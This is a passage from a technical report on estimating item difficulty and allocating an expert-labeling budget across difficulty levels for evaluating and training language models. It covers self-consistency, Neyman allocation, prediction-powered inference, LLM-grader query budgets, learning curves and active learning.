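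**Disagreement between samples.** A lab can ask the model the same question many times and see how often it gives its most common answer. If that answer makes up 30% of the samples, the pass rate in those samples is at most 30%, because the correct answer can't appear more often than the most common one. High agreement doesn't guarantee a high pass rate, because the model may be repeating a mistake.

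Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often a model's repeated answers agree but are wrong, using 265,000 samples from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples on 77% of its GPQA results, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. For a smaller model instructed to reason step by step, 28% of the high-agreement answers were wrong. A lab that skipped high-agreement items as "easy" would therefore skip many items on which an expert would correct the model.

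Reasoning seems to make a model's remaining errors harder to spot. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons (five benchmarks, two model sizes), two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. On GPQA, for example, the larger model's probability of a match rose from 0.61 to 0.74. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so a lab would have fewer errors to find, but it would also have less disagreement between answers to help find them.

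Treating the majority answer as correct adds no information, because the pass rate against that answer is the same as the agreement rate. The majority answer would also be wrong for most hard items. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that majority voting on 198 hard science problems reached only 37% accuracy for one small model and 31% for another.

**Model confidence.** The lab can instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems in geometric analysis and rate its chance of resolving each one. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved 10%. The forecasts still helped to rank the problems. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher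 forecast about 71% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.71), compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is imprecise because the model solved only nine problems, and the list excluded every problem the model rated below 50%.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a similar pattern in an earlier test on 1,140 programming tasks. All the models overestimated their success, though most could rank the tasks better than chance. So a lab can use a model's confidence to decide which items to look at first, but a stated 60% chance of success doesn't mean the item belongs in the medium level.

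Predicting difficulty from the question text alone would cost almost nothing. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, trained a predictor on numerical summaries of question texts and on models' past results. It worked well for new questions from the same benchmark. When they used it to rank questions from a different benchmark by difficulty for a given model, AUROC fell much closer to 0.5, the level of guessing. Those scores were the 90th percentile across models, so the predictor did worse for most models. A lab moving into a new specialty would likewise need predictions for questions unlike those used in training.

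Language models' difficulty ratings are a weak guide to which items are hard. Li and colleagues showed models each exam question along with its correct answer and asked how hard students would find it. The ratings' average correlation with the students' results was 0.28 across four exams and 0.13 on the medical one. The ratings also predicted the models' own mistakes poorly, with an average AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

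In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) score several candidate answers for plausibility and rate a question as harder when plausibility is spread more evenly among them. On four question-answering datasets, their method beat estimates based on readability, document retrieval and the popularity of the subject. But it probably has the same weakness as agreement, since a question with one very plausible wrong answer would look easy.

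**A small labeled pilot.** The lab can pay experts to answer a random sample of items and measure the model's accuracy on them. With 50 items in a category and one attempt per item, the standard error of the accuracy is at most about 7 percentage points. This is the only one of the four methods that uses correct answers, and the lab can keep the labels for training or testing. But at $1,330 per label, labeling 50 items in each of three categories would cost about $200,000, a fifth of the medical lab's budget.

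A pilot also estimates difficulty better for categories than for single items. Kelly and colleagues gave each original prompt three close variants, changing details such as names or layout. For the 12 best models, failing one prompt only weakly predicted failure on its variants. In one group of four prompts, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 failed attempts, and the other three prompts together produced 11. A pilot therefore works best alongside a cheaper signal. The lab could sort items into bands by agreement, label a random few in each band, and measure how often high-agreement answers are wrong in its specialty.

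### How many samples an item needs

Even with a correct answer for every item, a pass rate from a few samples is imprecise. If the true pass rate is p and the lab draws k independent samples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/k). With p = 0.5 and k = 5, it is about 0.22.

Suppose the lab counts items with a measured pass rate below 30% as hard, those above 70% as easy, and the rest as medium. With five samples, it would misplace an item with a true pass rate of 50% about 38% of the time, counting it as hard or easy equally often. Twenty samples reduce this to 4%. But an item with a true pass rate of 65% still has about a 25% chance of being counted as easy, because it is close to the 70% cutoff.

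*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) estimated how well two independent measurements of the same small model would agree on which of 1,023 mathematics prompts are hard, defined as having a pass rate of at most 10%. Agreement was the number of prompts rated hard in both measurements divided by the number rated hard in at least one. The estimated overlap was 0.63 with eight samples per prompt and 0.73 with 16. An overlap of 0.80 takes about 40 samples per prompt, and 0.90 takes a projected 242. These numbers depend on how many prompts have pass rates near the 10% cutoff, so another lab would have to calculate its own.

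The overlap also depends on how the lab combines its samples. It was 0.88 when Chakma and colleagues used 128 samples per prompt for one estimate, but 0.79 when they split the same samples into four blocks and counted a prompt as hard only if it was hard in every block. A run of failures also does not always mean that the model can't solve a prompt. The procedure they were examining had discarded 218 prompts as never solved in training, but the model solved 116 of these at least once in 128 later attempts.

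Sampling can cost nearly as much as the label. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed, 40 attempts of 10,000 tokens each cost $6, compared with $7.70 for the easy item's label. For a hard item, 40 attempts of 500,000 tokens each cost $300, compared with $1,330 for the label.

A lab that only wants to divide its budget between levels may not need such precise estimates for each item. Five samples on each of 1,000 items give the average pass rate with a sampling error below one percentage point, even though many individual estimates are far off. In Chakma and colleagues' training runs, one selection rule removed 5% of the usable training signal and another removed 28%, but the resulting models were within one point of each other in accuracy. The experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size, so it doesn't show that misplaced items are harmless.

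## Spreading expert labels across difficulty levels to measure a model

A lab that buys labels to measure a model can calculate exactly how best to split them between difficulty levels, because the random error of an average follows a known formula. It can't do the same for training labels until it knows how quickly extra labels stop helping at each level.

Suppose the lab picks n_h of the model's answers at random from level h and asks experts whether each one is right. Let p_h be the share they accept and W_h the level's share of all items. The estimate of overall accuracy is the sum of W_h × p_h over the levels. The square of its standard error, the variance, is

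variance = Σ W_h² s_h² / n_h,

where s_h is the standard deviation of the outcome within the level. For grades of right or wrong, s_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). It is 0.5 when the model gets half the items right and about 0.22 when it gets 95% right, because grades vary little when nearly all of them are the same.

One more label at level h lowers the variance by about W_h² s_h² / n_h² and costs c_h. Marginal values are equal at the best split, so W_h² s_h² / (c_h n_h²) must be the same at every level. It follows that

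n_h is proportional to W_h s_h / √c_h.

Statisticians call this cost-adjusted Neyman allocation. For a budget of B, the number of labels is n_h = B × (W_h s_h / √c_h) / Σ W_j s_j √c_j, where the sum runs over all levels. A level gets more labels if it is common, if outcomes there vary a lot, or if its labels are cheap. Because of the square root, a level whose labels become four times as expensive gets half as many labels but twice as much money, relative to the other levels. In the earlier example with labels at $50 and $500, the formula puts about 30% of the money into hard items, which is why that split gave the most precise measurement.

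### A worked example

Suppose a lab has set aside $10,000 to measure a model (how much to take from training for this is a separate decision). Easy, medium and hard items make up 60%, 30% and 10% of users' questions. The model gets 95%, 70% and 40% of these items right, and labels cost $10, $40 and $160 each, respectively. The table compares four ways to spend the money.

| Rule | Easy labels | Medium labels | Hard labels | Standard error of overall accuracy | Budget needed to match the best rule |
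| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neyman allocation | 217 | 114 | 20 | 1.90 points | $10,000 |
| In proportion to users' questions | 176 | 88 | 29 | 1.98 points | $10,850 |
| Equal money per level | 333 | 83 | 21 | 1.98 points | $10,860 |
| Equal number of items per level | 48 | 48 | 48 | 2.84 points | $22,280 |

Avoiding a bad rule matters much more than finding the best one. Two simple rules come within 0.08 points of the optimum, although one buys almost twice as many easy labels as the other. A lab that buys equal numbers of easy, medium and hard items would need more than twice the budget for the same precision, because it would spend 76% of its money on hard items, which are only a tenth of the questions.

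Sorting the items into levels also helps more than choosing among the good rules. If the lab graded 294 answers picked at random and took a plain average, it would spend about $10,000 and have a standard error of 2.24 points. Some random samples contain too many hard items and others too few, and fixing the number from each level removes this error.

The lab doesn't know s_h in advance, since it depends on the accuracy the lab is trying to measure, but rough guesses are good enough. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, prove that if every guess of s_h² is within a factor of two of the truth, the variance of the final estimate is at most 12.5% above the minimum. This makes the standard error at most about 6% larger. Overestimating every s_h by the same factor does no harm, because only the ratios between levels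 affect the split. In the example, a lab that knew nothing about the accuracies could assume that s_h was the same at every level and still get a standard error of 2.00 points.

All these figures are for overall accuracy. Under the Neyman split, the lab buys only 20 hard labels, so its estimate of the model's accuracy on hard items alone has a standard error of about 11 points. If the lab wanted to publish a score for each level and minimize the largest standard error among them, it should make n_h proportional to s_h² and ignore prices. It would then buy about 10 easy, 44 medium and 51 hard labels. Each level's score would have a standard error of about 7 points, but the standard error of overall accuracy would rise to 4.7 points.

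### Optimal design and the information in one item

Optimal experimental design extends this calculation to several unknown quantities. With three unknown accuracies, the values that remain plausible after the test form a three-dimensional region, and a D-optimal design minimizes its volume. The D stands for determinant, a number that is calculated from the variances and covariances of the estimates and grows with the volume.

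For three separate samples, the volume is proportional to the product of the three standard errors, s_h / √n_h. That product is smallest when the lab spends the same amount on each level, so the equal-money rule in the table is D-optimal. The shares W_h and the spreads s_h don't affect this split, because halving any standard error halves the volume. D-optimality therefore suits a lab that wants to know about every level and has no reason to favor one.

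The best design changes if the lab assumes that a single ability explains the model's results at every level, as the Rasch model does. The lab then has only one number to estimate, and the value of an item depends on how much its outcome reveals about that number. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which for a right-or-wrong item is

(change in p per unit of ability)² / (p(1 − p)).

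The numerator is large when a slightly better model would do noticeably better on the item, and the denominator is the random variation in the outcome. In the Rasch model, the change in p per unit of ability is p(1 − p), so the information is also p(1 − p). The information is highest, at 0.25, when the model being measured has an even chance of getting the item right. An item that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong provides little information because the lab could have predicted the result.

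For a model of ability 1, an item of difficulty 1 carries information of 0.25, while items of difficulty −1 and 3 carry about 0.105. To estimate the ability with a standard error of 0.2, the lab would need 100 items of difficulty 1, or 238 items of difficulty −1 or 3. But the most useful difficulty depends on the model. For a model of ability −1, an item of difficulty 3 carries information of only 0.018, and the lab would learn most from items of difficulty −1. A test meant for both models needs items with difficulties ranging from −1 to 1.

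The quantity p(1 − p) is also s_h² in Neyman's formula, but there it measures how noisy the accuracy at one level is. The two approaches can divide the budget very differently. In the worked example, a dollar buys 0.0048 units of information from easy items, 0.0053 from medium ones and 0.0015 from hard ones. A lab that trusted the Rasch model would spend everything on medium items and calculate the accuracy on hard items from the fitted ability. Under Neyman allocation, a third of the money goes to hard items, because the method doesn't rely on results at one level to predict those at another. The Rasch shortcut is risky if the tested model's ability is uneven across specialties.

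### Correcting an automated grader with expert labels

A lab can often have an automated grader score every answer for very little money, but the average score will be wrong if the grader is too lenient or too strict. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses expert labels to correct it. The lab averages the grader's scores over all the answers, then has experts grade a random sample and adds the mean gap between expert and grader:

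estimate = (average grader score on all answers) + (average of expert grade − grader score on the labeled sample).

Suppose an automated grader accepts 86% of a model's 10,000 medical answers. Physicians grade 200 of them and accept 81%, while the grader accepts 87% of the same 200. The physicians' rate is 6 points lower, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 80%. If the physicians and the grader disagree on one answer in ten, the standard error of this estimate is about 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the physicians' grades alone. Without the grader, physicians would need to grade about 310 answers for the same precision.

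The estimate is more precise because the experts only have to measure the grader's errors. With many grader scores, the estimate's variance is close to Var(expert grade − grader score) / n, where n is the number of expert labels. But a bad grader can make the estimate worse. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tested PPI on 68 survey questions, using language models' guesses of each respondent's answers as the grader scores. Standard PPI had a higher variance than an estimate from the human answers alone on 37 questions and essentially the same variance on 21.

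A later version, PPI++, multiplies the grader's scores by a weight λ, which these methods usually keep between 0 and 1. The best weight is the covariance of expert grades and grader scores divided by the variance of the grader scores, where values below 0 are set to 0 and values above 1 are set to 1. When the grader's scores don't improve the estimate, λ is 0 and the estimate is the average expert grade. The best weight was 0 for 26 of the 68 questions.

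Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, make the correction separately for each group of items. They expect this to help when the grader is more reliable on some items than others. For instance, it may grade answers about the capital of France well but answers about the best way to cook a hamburger poorly. A grader may also be better at confirming a correct answer that appears in Wikipedia than at refuting a wrong one it finds nothing about.

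### Experts should go where the grader is unpredictable

With this correction, Neyman's formula still applies, but s_h becomes the standard deviation of (expert grade − λ × grader score) at level h, which is roughly the spread of the grader's errors. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the square of this standard deviation "rectification difficulty".

The spread of a grader's errors is different from their average. If a grader scores every answer exactly one point too high, its accuracy is poor but its errors have no spread, so one expert label is enough to correct it. A grader that gives every answer the correct average score looks accurate, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are better, so the experts have to do as much work as if the lab had no grader.

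Both patterns appear in Ye and Yoganarasimhan's survey data, which they divided into 14 kinds of task. The language model had its fourth-highest accuracy on questions about anchoring (the pull of an irrelevant number on people's estimates), but its guesses barely reduced the variance. Its accuracy ranked eleventh on questions about the framing of a choice, but the remaining variance was less than half as large. A lab would therefore have chosen badly if it had assigned people to the questions where the model was least accurate.

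The same can happen with difficulty levels. In the $10,000 example, suppose the hard questions end in a named disease, which the grader can easily compare with a confirmed diagnosis. The medium questions ask for open-ended advice, which it grades erratically. If the spread of its errors is 0.15 on easy items, 0.45 on medium ones and 0.20 on hard ones, the best split is about 205 easy, 153 medium and 11 hard labels. The hard items' share of the money falls from 33% to 18%, although they are as hard as before for the model and the physicians.

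Disagreement among the experts also adds to the spread. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) compared people's answers to the 68 questions with the same people's answers in an earlier wave of the survey. The average agreement was 0.817, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.757 between the language model's guesses and the people's answers. Part of the remaining variance is therefore inconsistency that no grader could predict. If physicians are inconsistent about diagnostic puzzles, a better grader will only partly reduce the number of labels the lab needs.

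### Dividing queries to automated graders

Four papers from 2026 work out how to use square-root rules like these, or close variants, when the spreads are unknown. Two allocate queries to automated graders, and the two by Ye and coauthors allocate human labels.

A language model that grades the same answer twice may give different scores, so labs often ask several times and average the scores. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) divides a fixed number of these queries between answers to make the largest error on any single answer as small as possible. To do this, the number of queries for each answer should be proportional to the variance of its scores. If one answer's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and another's have a standard deviation of 3, the second should get nine times as many queries. To minimize the total squared error instead, a lab would give it only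 three times as many.

Their method starts by querying the grader equally often about every answer. It then calculates a cautious upper limit for the variance of each answer's scores, divides it by the number of queries made about that answer so far, and sends the next query to the answer with the highest result. The upper limit protects against stopping too soon on an answer whose first few scores happened to agree.

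Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, with 30 stored ratings per pair from each of two small language models. With 50,000 queries, their method's largest error was close to that of equal allocation with 100,000, which they describe as using about half as many queries. Across the eight combinations of grader and rated quality, their method with half the queries did better than equal allocation in four and worse in four. The result also depends on the length of the equal phase, which took 20,164 queries in the main tests. When they shortened it to 10,807, the advantage had almost vanished by 50,000 queries.

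*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several graders with different prices. For each answer, the lab should use only the grader with the lowest product of price and variance. For example, a grader that costs 1 cent per score and has a variance of 4 is better value than one that costs 5 cents and has a variance of 1, because averaging four of the first grader's scores gives the same precision for 4 cents. If the goal is to minimize total squared error, the number of queries per answer is proportional to s/√c, as in Neyman's rule, where s is the chosen grader's standard deviation on that answer and c is its price. Saha and colleagues' rule is the special case where there is one grader and the goal is to minimize the worst-case error.

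To estimate the variances, Lee and colleagues query every grader about every answer in a pilot phase and add a safety margin to each estimated standard deviation. They compute the final scores from new queries, so that a chance result in the pilot can't affect both the allocation and the scores. In simulations and on ratings from three language models, this method had lower error than equal allocation and came close to the error achieved with known variances. They show the improvement as error curves for different budgets and don't give a single figure for queries saved. Their tests on real ratings gave all three graders the same price, so the evidence for choosing between graders with different prices comes from simulated data.

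Both methods estimate the average score a grader would give after unlimited queries. If that average differs from the experts' judgment, more queries won't remove the difference. Lee and colleagues assume that graders are unbiased. Their error on the real ratings stopped falling before it reached zero, possibly because those graders were biased.

Using many different graders only partly solves the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 language models label three sets of language questions that many people had already answered. The models' combined labels matched the distribution of people's answers about as well as 2.3 to 3.8 human labels per question would. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only 2.4 to 4.0 human labels per question. A lab therefore can't replace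 experts by buying more grader queries, though allocating those queries carefully leaves more money for experts.

### Dividing human labels

Ye, Lyu and Tao learn the spreads while they collect human labels. They begin with three labels per question. After each further label, they recalculate the weight λ and the spread for that question, then choose the question where they expect another label to reduce variance the most per dollar. Like Saha and colleagues, they deliberately use a high estimate of each variance so that they return to questions with few labels.

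In simulations with 100 questions, this allocation needed 18% to 23% fewer labels than equal allocation to reach the same error, when equal allocation used 1,000 to 2,000 labels. Both used PPI++, so the saving comes entirely from the allocation. On the 68 real survey questions, the saving was only 2.5% to 4.5% with 2,000 or more labels. Equal allocation was better below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question.

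Most of the problems occurred with questions that had two possible answers. If the first few people agree, the estimated variance is close to zero, and the method moves on while its estimate of the average is still poor. A lab would often have the same problem with easy items. A model that gets 95% of them right has a 77% chance of getting five in a row right, and a naive calculation would then set s_h to zero and allocate no more labels to easy items. Assuming a minimum spread, or combining the pilot result with a prior guess, avoids this.

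Ye and Yoganarasimhan instead predict the spreads before collecting any labels. They train a model to predict rectification difficulty from a question's wording, using past surveys that both people and a language model answered. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the true values on the 68 questions and 0.48 on 133 questions from a large political survey.

Compared with equal allocation and a plain average of human answers, their method reduced squared error by 11.4% on the 68 questions and by 10.5% on the political survey. With perfect knowledge of the spreads, the reductions would have been 14.5% and 17.1%. PPI++ alone, with labels still spread equally, accounted for 3.6 and 1.5 percentage points of the reductions, so most of the gain came from allocating the labels unequally.

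The two methods' results for the 68 questions can be roughly compared if the baseline for both is equal allocation with a plain average. Ye and Yoganarasimhan needed 9% fewer labels by their variance formula, while Ye and colleagues needed 4.4% fewer when the baseline used 2,000 labels. Good predictions from old data seem to help more than learning from scratch when labels are scarce. However, the formula leaves out the error from estimating λ with few labels, so it probably overstates the first method's savings somewhat. A medical lab that has kept physicians' grades and grader scores from earlier projects could make similar predictions.

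These modest savings come from surveys of people's opinions and choices, where every label had the same price. Ye and colleagues also tried invented differences in price and importance. Their method's error was up to 18% lower than equal allocation's when only one factor varied more than in the original data, and up to 40% lower when price, importance and difficulty varied together. When they made all the questions similarly difficult, equal allocation was best. A lab's hard labels may cost over a hundred times as much as its easy ones, so it has more to gain than these results suggest. But the lab already knows the prices and can use them in Neyman's formula without a learning algorithm.

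### When a simple split is enough

Labs can also use a grader's scores to sort the answers instead of correcting the average. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, divided answers into ten bins by score, took human labels from each bin in proportion to its size, and averaged only the human labels. They tested this on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. In their main comparisons, with a quarter of the answers labeled, adding the best fixed PPI-style correction reduced squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because sorting had already captured most of the useful information in the scores.

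Moving labels between bins sometimes gave larger gains, but it could also make the estimate worse. Suppose a grader is highly confident that every answer in a bin is good. The lab then expects no variation in that bin and buys only two labels for it, even though physicians would reject a fifth of the answers. For the 19 systems, Liu and colleagues used a pilot to adjust the number of labels per bin, then moved that split partway back toward one based on the scores alone. This beat the score-based split for 17 systems. On the preference data, the same procedure helped in only one of eight settings.

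The pilot also made the confidence intervals less reliable. When Liu and colleagues combined the pilot labels with the later ones, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bins and adding anything more complicated only if there is evidence for it. A lab whose hard labels cost far more than its easy ones could reasonably use Neyman's formula to set the number of labels per difficulty level, then use score bins within each level.

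In Liu and colleagues' tests, a lower estimation error for each system didn't always make it easier to pick the best one. A lab that wants to choose between two models should therefore measure the difference between them directly. If experts grade both models' answers to the same questions, Neyman's formula applies with s_h as the standard deviation of the difference between the two grades and c_h as the price of grading both answers. The grades don't differ on questions that both models get right or both get wrong, so the lab should put more of its money into the levels where one model often succeeds and the other fails, even if neither model finds those levels especially hard.

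## How the value of training labels falls as more are bought

The thousandth answer to a routine question about drug doses usually improves a model less than the tenth did. To divide a training budget, a lab has to know how fast returns diminish at each difficulty level. A learning curve shows this by plotting a model's error against its number of training labels. Much of the curve often follows a power law:

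error at level h = a_h × n_h^(−b) + d_h

The constant a_h sets how large the error is for a given number of labels, and b sets how steeply the error falls as labels are added. The constant d_h is a floor that more labels can't lower, for instance because some of the answers are wrong. Halving the part of the error above the floor takes 4 times as many labels if b is 0.5, and 32 times as many if b is 0.2.

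### The equal-marginal-value rule

One more label at level h lowers that level's error by about b × a_h / n_h^(1+b). Multiplying by W_h, the level's share of users' questions, gives the effect on overall error, and dividing by the price c_h gives the marginal value of a dollar:

marginal value = b W_h a_h / (c_h n_h^(1+b))

At the best split this is the same at every level, so

n_h is proportional to (W_h a_h / c_h)^(1/(1+b)).

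Rolf and colleagues prove the version of the rule without prices. The floor d_h does not appear in the rule because the lab can't change it. The rule assumes that b is the same at every level and that labels at one level don't help at another. If b is 0.5 and labels at one level become eight times as expensive, the number of labels bought at that level should fall to a quarter of what it was, relative to the other levels, and the money spent on them should double.

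Suppose a lab has $1 million for training labels, and the question shares (60%, 30% and 10%) and prices ($10, $40 and $160) are the same as in the measurement example. Let b be 0.5, let a_h be 5, 10 and 15 for easy, medium and hard items, and ignore the floors.

| Rule | Easy labels | Medium labels | Hard labels | Overall error | Budget needed to match the best rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
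| Equal marginal value | 23,950 | 9,510 | 2,380 | 8.1% | $1 million |
| In proportion to users' questions | 17,650 | 8,820 | 2,940 | 8.2% | $1.03 million |
| Equal money per level | 33,330 | 8,330 | 2,080 | 8.2% | $1.03 million |
| Equal number of items per level | 4,760 | 4,760 | 4,760 | 10.9% | $1.8 million |

As with measurement, two crude rules do almost as well as the best one, and buying equal numbers of labels at each difficulty wastes a lot of money. The best rule also works well despite fairly large mistakes in its inputs. If the lab estimated a_h for hard items at 60 when it was really 15, it would spend 61% of its money on them instead of 38%, and overall error would rise only to 8.7%.

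In the formula, n_h is the number of labels the lab has at a difficulty level, including old ones. A lab that already owned 40,000 easy labels would buy no more of them and divide the money between medium and hard items.

If b differs between levels, the best split changes with the budget. For example, if b is 0.5 for easy items and 0.25 for hard ones, a lab that buys ten times as many easy labels should buy about 16 times as many hard ones, because the value of hard labels falls more slowly.

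The rule is hard to apply because the lab doesn't know a_h or b before it buys labels. Rolf and colleagues tried to estimate them from a pilot of 2,500 book reviews in each of two genres, to find the split that would give the lowest error in whichever genre the model predicted worse. Across ten random pilots, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new training set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. On average, the recommended splits still gave lower error on the worse genre than an equal split or one proportional to the population, without raising overall error. But a lab that committed its whole budget after one pilot could have chosen a split far from the best one.

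### Measured learning curves

In *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) measured how the score of a simple classifier changed with the number of training labels. The classifier counts short strings of characters and has no pretraining. On one task, sorting news articles by topic in 16 languages used in Africa, it reached an average of 72% of its full-training-set score with 100 labels and 90% with 400. The median language needed 800 labels to reach 95%, so they advise planning for 400 to 800.

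In the English results, going from 100 to 400 labels raised the score from 0.67 to 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1. The next 2,900 labels raised it only to 0.89, so on average each added about a twentieth as much as each of the previous 300.

Judging the sentiment of tweets took far more labels. Across 12 languages, the classifier averaged 63% of its full-data score with 100 labels and 78% with 400, and in 11 of them the score was still rising when the data ran out. Based on fitted curves, reaching 95% would take a median of about 2,300 labels, with a range of 700 to 8,000 across languages. The classifier may need even more labels to approach its limit, because these figures are relative to its score on the full dataset, which more data might have raised.

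The value of a label also depends on the lab's other data and on whether its model is pretrained. When Vangala and colleagues added news data from the other languages, scores rose by an average of 0.20 with 25 labels in the target language, but by almost nothing with 800. Pretraining can have a larger effect. They cite earlier work in which a large pretrained model reached about 93% of its full performance on the news task with ten examples per topic, and they describe the choice as 40 labels with a large model or 400 with a simple one. A lab training a language model should therefore expect different numbers.

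The steepness b varies widely too. Rolf and colleagues fitted values of about 0.5 for sorting photographs into air and land, but only 0.13 to 0.20 for telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier estimates of 0.35 to 0.48 for machine translation and about 0.095 for pretraining a language model on text. A lab can't safely borrow an exponent from another task, and it needs a pilot whose items resemble its users' questions. In the Amharic tweets, for example, 52% of the training labels were neutral while 67% of the test labels were negative, and the classifier's score with 100 labels was only 0.09.

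### Why the best difficulty changes with the size of the budget

In several experiments, small budgets were best spent on easy or typical items and large budgets on hard or unusual ones. This would not happen if every level followed a power law with the same exponent b, because a larger budget would then buy more of the same mixture.

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, explain this with a model of two regions that don't help each other. In their example, 80% of items are in an easy region, where the error after m_1 labels is e^(−m_1). The other 20% are hard, and each label there counts only a tenth as much, so the error after m_2 labels is e^(−0.1 m_2). The unit for m is arbitrary. If the lab has labeled a random sample of size m, the next label lowers overall error by

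- 0.8 × e^(−0.8m) if it is easy
- 0.02 × e^(−0.02m) if it is hard.

At the start, the easy label is worth 40 times as much as the hard label. But its value falls much faster, and the hard label is worth more once m passes about 4.7.

Their proof of the switch requires an error that falls faster than any power law. With a single power law there is no switch, and by their own test the lab should give the hard region more than its share of labels at every budget. The switch might still occur in practice because real curves often start flat. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) describes a first stretch in which a model with very few examples does little better than guessing. A power law has no such stretch, so a lab that assumes one and follows the equal-marginal-value rule will always buy a few hard labels, even if so few are useless.

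Hacohen and colleagues tested the idea on image recognition. Their method, TypiClust, groups unlabeled images by similarity and selects the most typical image in each of the largest groups that have no label yet. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, labeling ten images chosen this way gave 93.2% accuracy when the model also learned from the unlabeled images, a 39.4% improvement over labeling ten random images. With one to ten labels per category in each round, the usual methods, which mostly select images with uncertain predictions, did no better than random choice.

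A model trained on ten labels estimates its own uncertainty poorly, which could have explained why choosing uncertain images failed. To check, the researchers trained a second network on all the CIFAR-10 labels and used its more reliable uncertainty estimates to choose images. Accuracy was even lower than with the ordinary uncertainty methods, so the problem at small budgets was the uncertain images themselves.

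Sorscher and colleagues found a similar switch when discarding training data. They began with a perceptron, a simple model that draws one flat boundary between two classes. A "teacher" perceptron labels random points, and a "student" learns from them. The researchers used a briefly trained student to rank the points by difficulty, with those nearest the boundary counted as hardest, and then trained a new student on a fraction of them. When the original dataset was small, keeping the easiest points worked better because they show roughly where the boundary is. Keeping the hardest points worked better when the dataset was large, because the student could then easily learn the boundary's rough position and needed the hard points to refine it.

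With random selection, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/n. Sorscher and colleagues could make it fall at least exponentially by keeping a shrinking fraction of a growing pool, but only with a very accurate ranking. When the ranking student's boundary was 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of the data eventually brought no benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit was 46%.

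The same switch appeared in image experiments on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the best rankings made it possible to discard about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. A network pretrained on other images needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match training on all of it. This suggests that pretrained models may need fewer labels before hard items become worth buying.

Most of these rankings save computing rather than expert time, since they need a label for every image before discarding any. Sorscher and colleagues also tested one that needs no labels, which measures how far an image is from the center of its group of similar images. It matched the best label-based ranking until they kept only 70% to 80% of the data. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* gives a more pessimistic assessment of deeper cuts.

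*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that rankings of this general kind are unsuitable for selecting 30% of the data or less. A lab that can afford to label one question in a hundred would be selecting only 1%.

Later theory supports the switch but adds conditions. For a two-class problem, *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026) proves that the best all-or-nothing selection rule is to keep hard examples (with a slight modification) when examples are plentiful relative to the number of input dimensions, and easy ones when examples are scarce. In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025), the best choice also depends on how accurate the labels are and how reliably the lab can rank difficulty.

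The evidence from language models is mixed. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* cites two projects, LIMO and s1, in which small sets of valid, challenging examples greatly improved models' reasoning, but it also cites work that favors using more data. The LIMO and s1 results fit the theory if the models had already learned the basics in pretraining. They don't show that difficulty alone caused the improvement, because the developers also selected for valid answers.

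Single labels can change places in the same way as difficulty levels. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, measured how much adding one example z to a dataset of size k improves a model, averaged over many random datasets. The improvement was close to

c(z) / k^α(z),

where both c and α depend on the example. The exponent α was often between 1 and 1.5. Suppose one label is worth 10/k^1.5 and another 0.5/k. The first is more valuable in datasets of fewer than 400 examples, and the second in larger ones.

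The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in average value across three datasets and three kinds of small model. Covert and colleagues needed about 100 measurements of the difference between training with and without an example to fit the formula for that example. Doing this for a language model would take a great deal of compute, and it requires the example's label. A lab could more realistically fit one curve per difficulty level.

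### Uncertainty sampling and its failures

Uncertainty sampling, the best-known form of active learning, chooses individual items to label. The lab trains a model on the labels it has and runs it on the unlabeled items. Experts then label the items on which the model is least certain, and the lab adds those labels to the training set and trains again. It repeats this until the money runs out.

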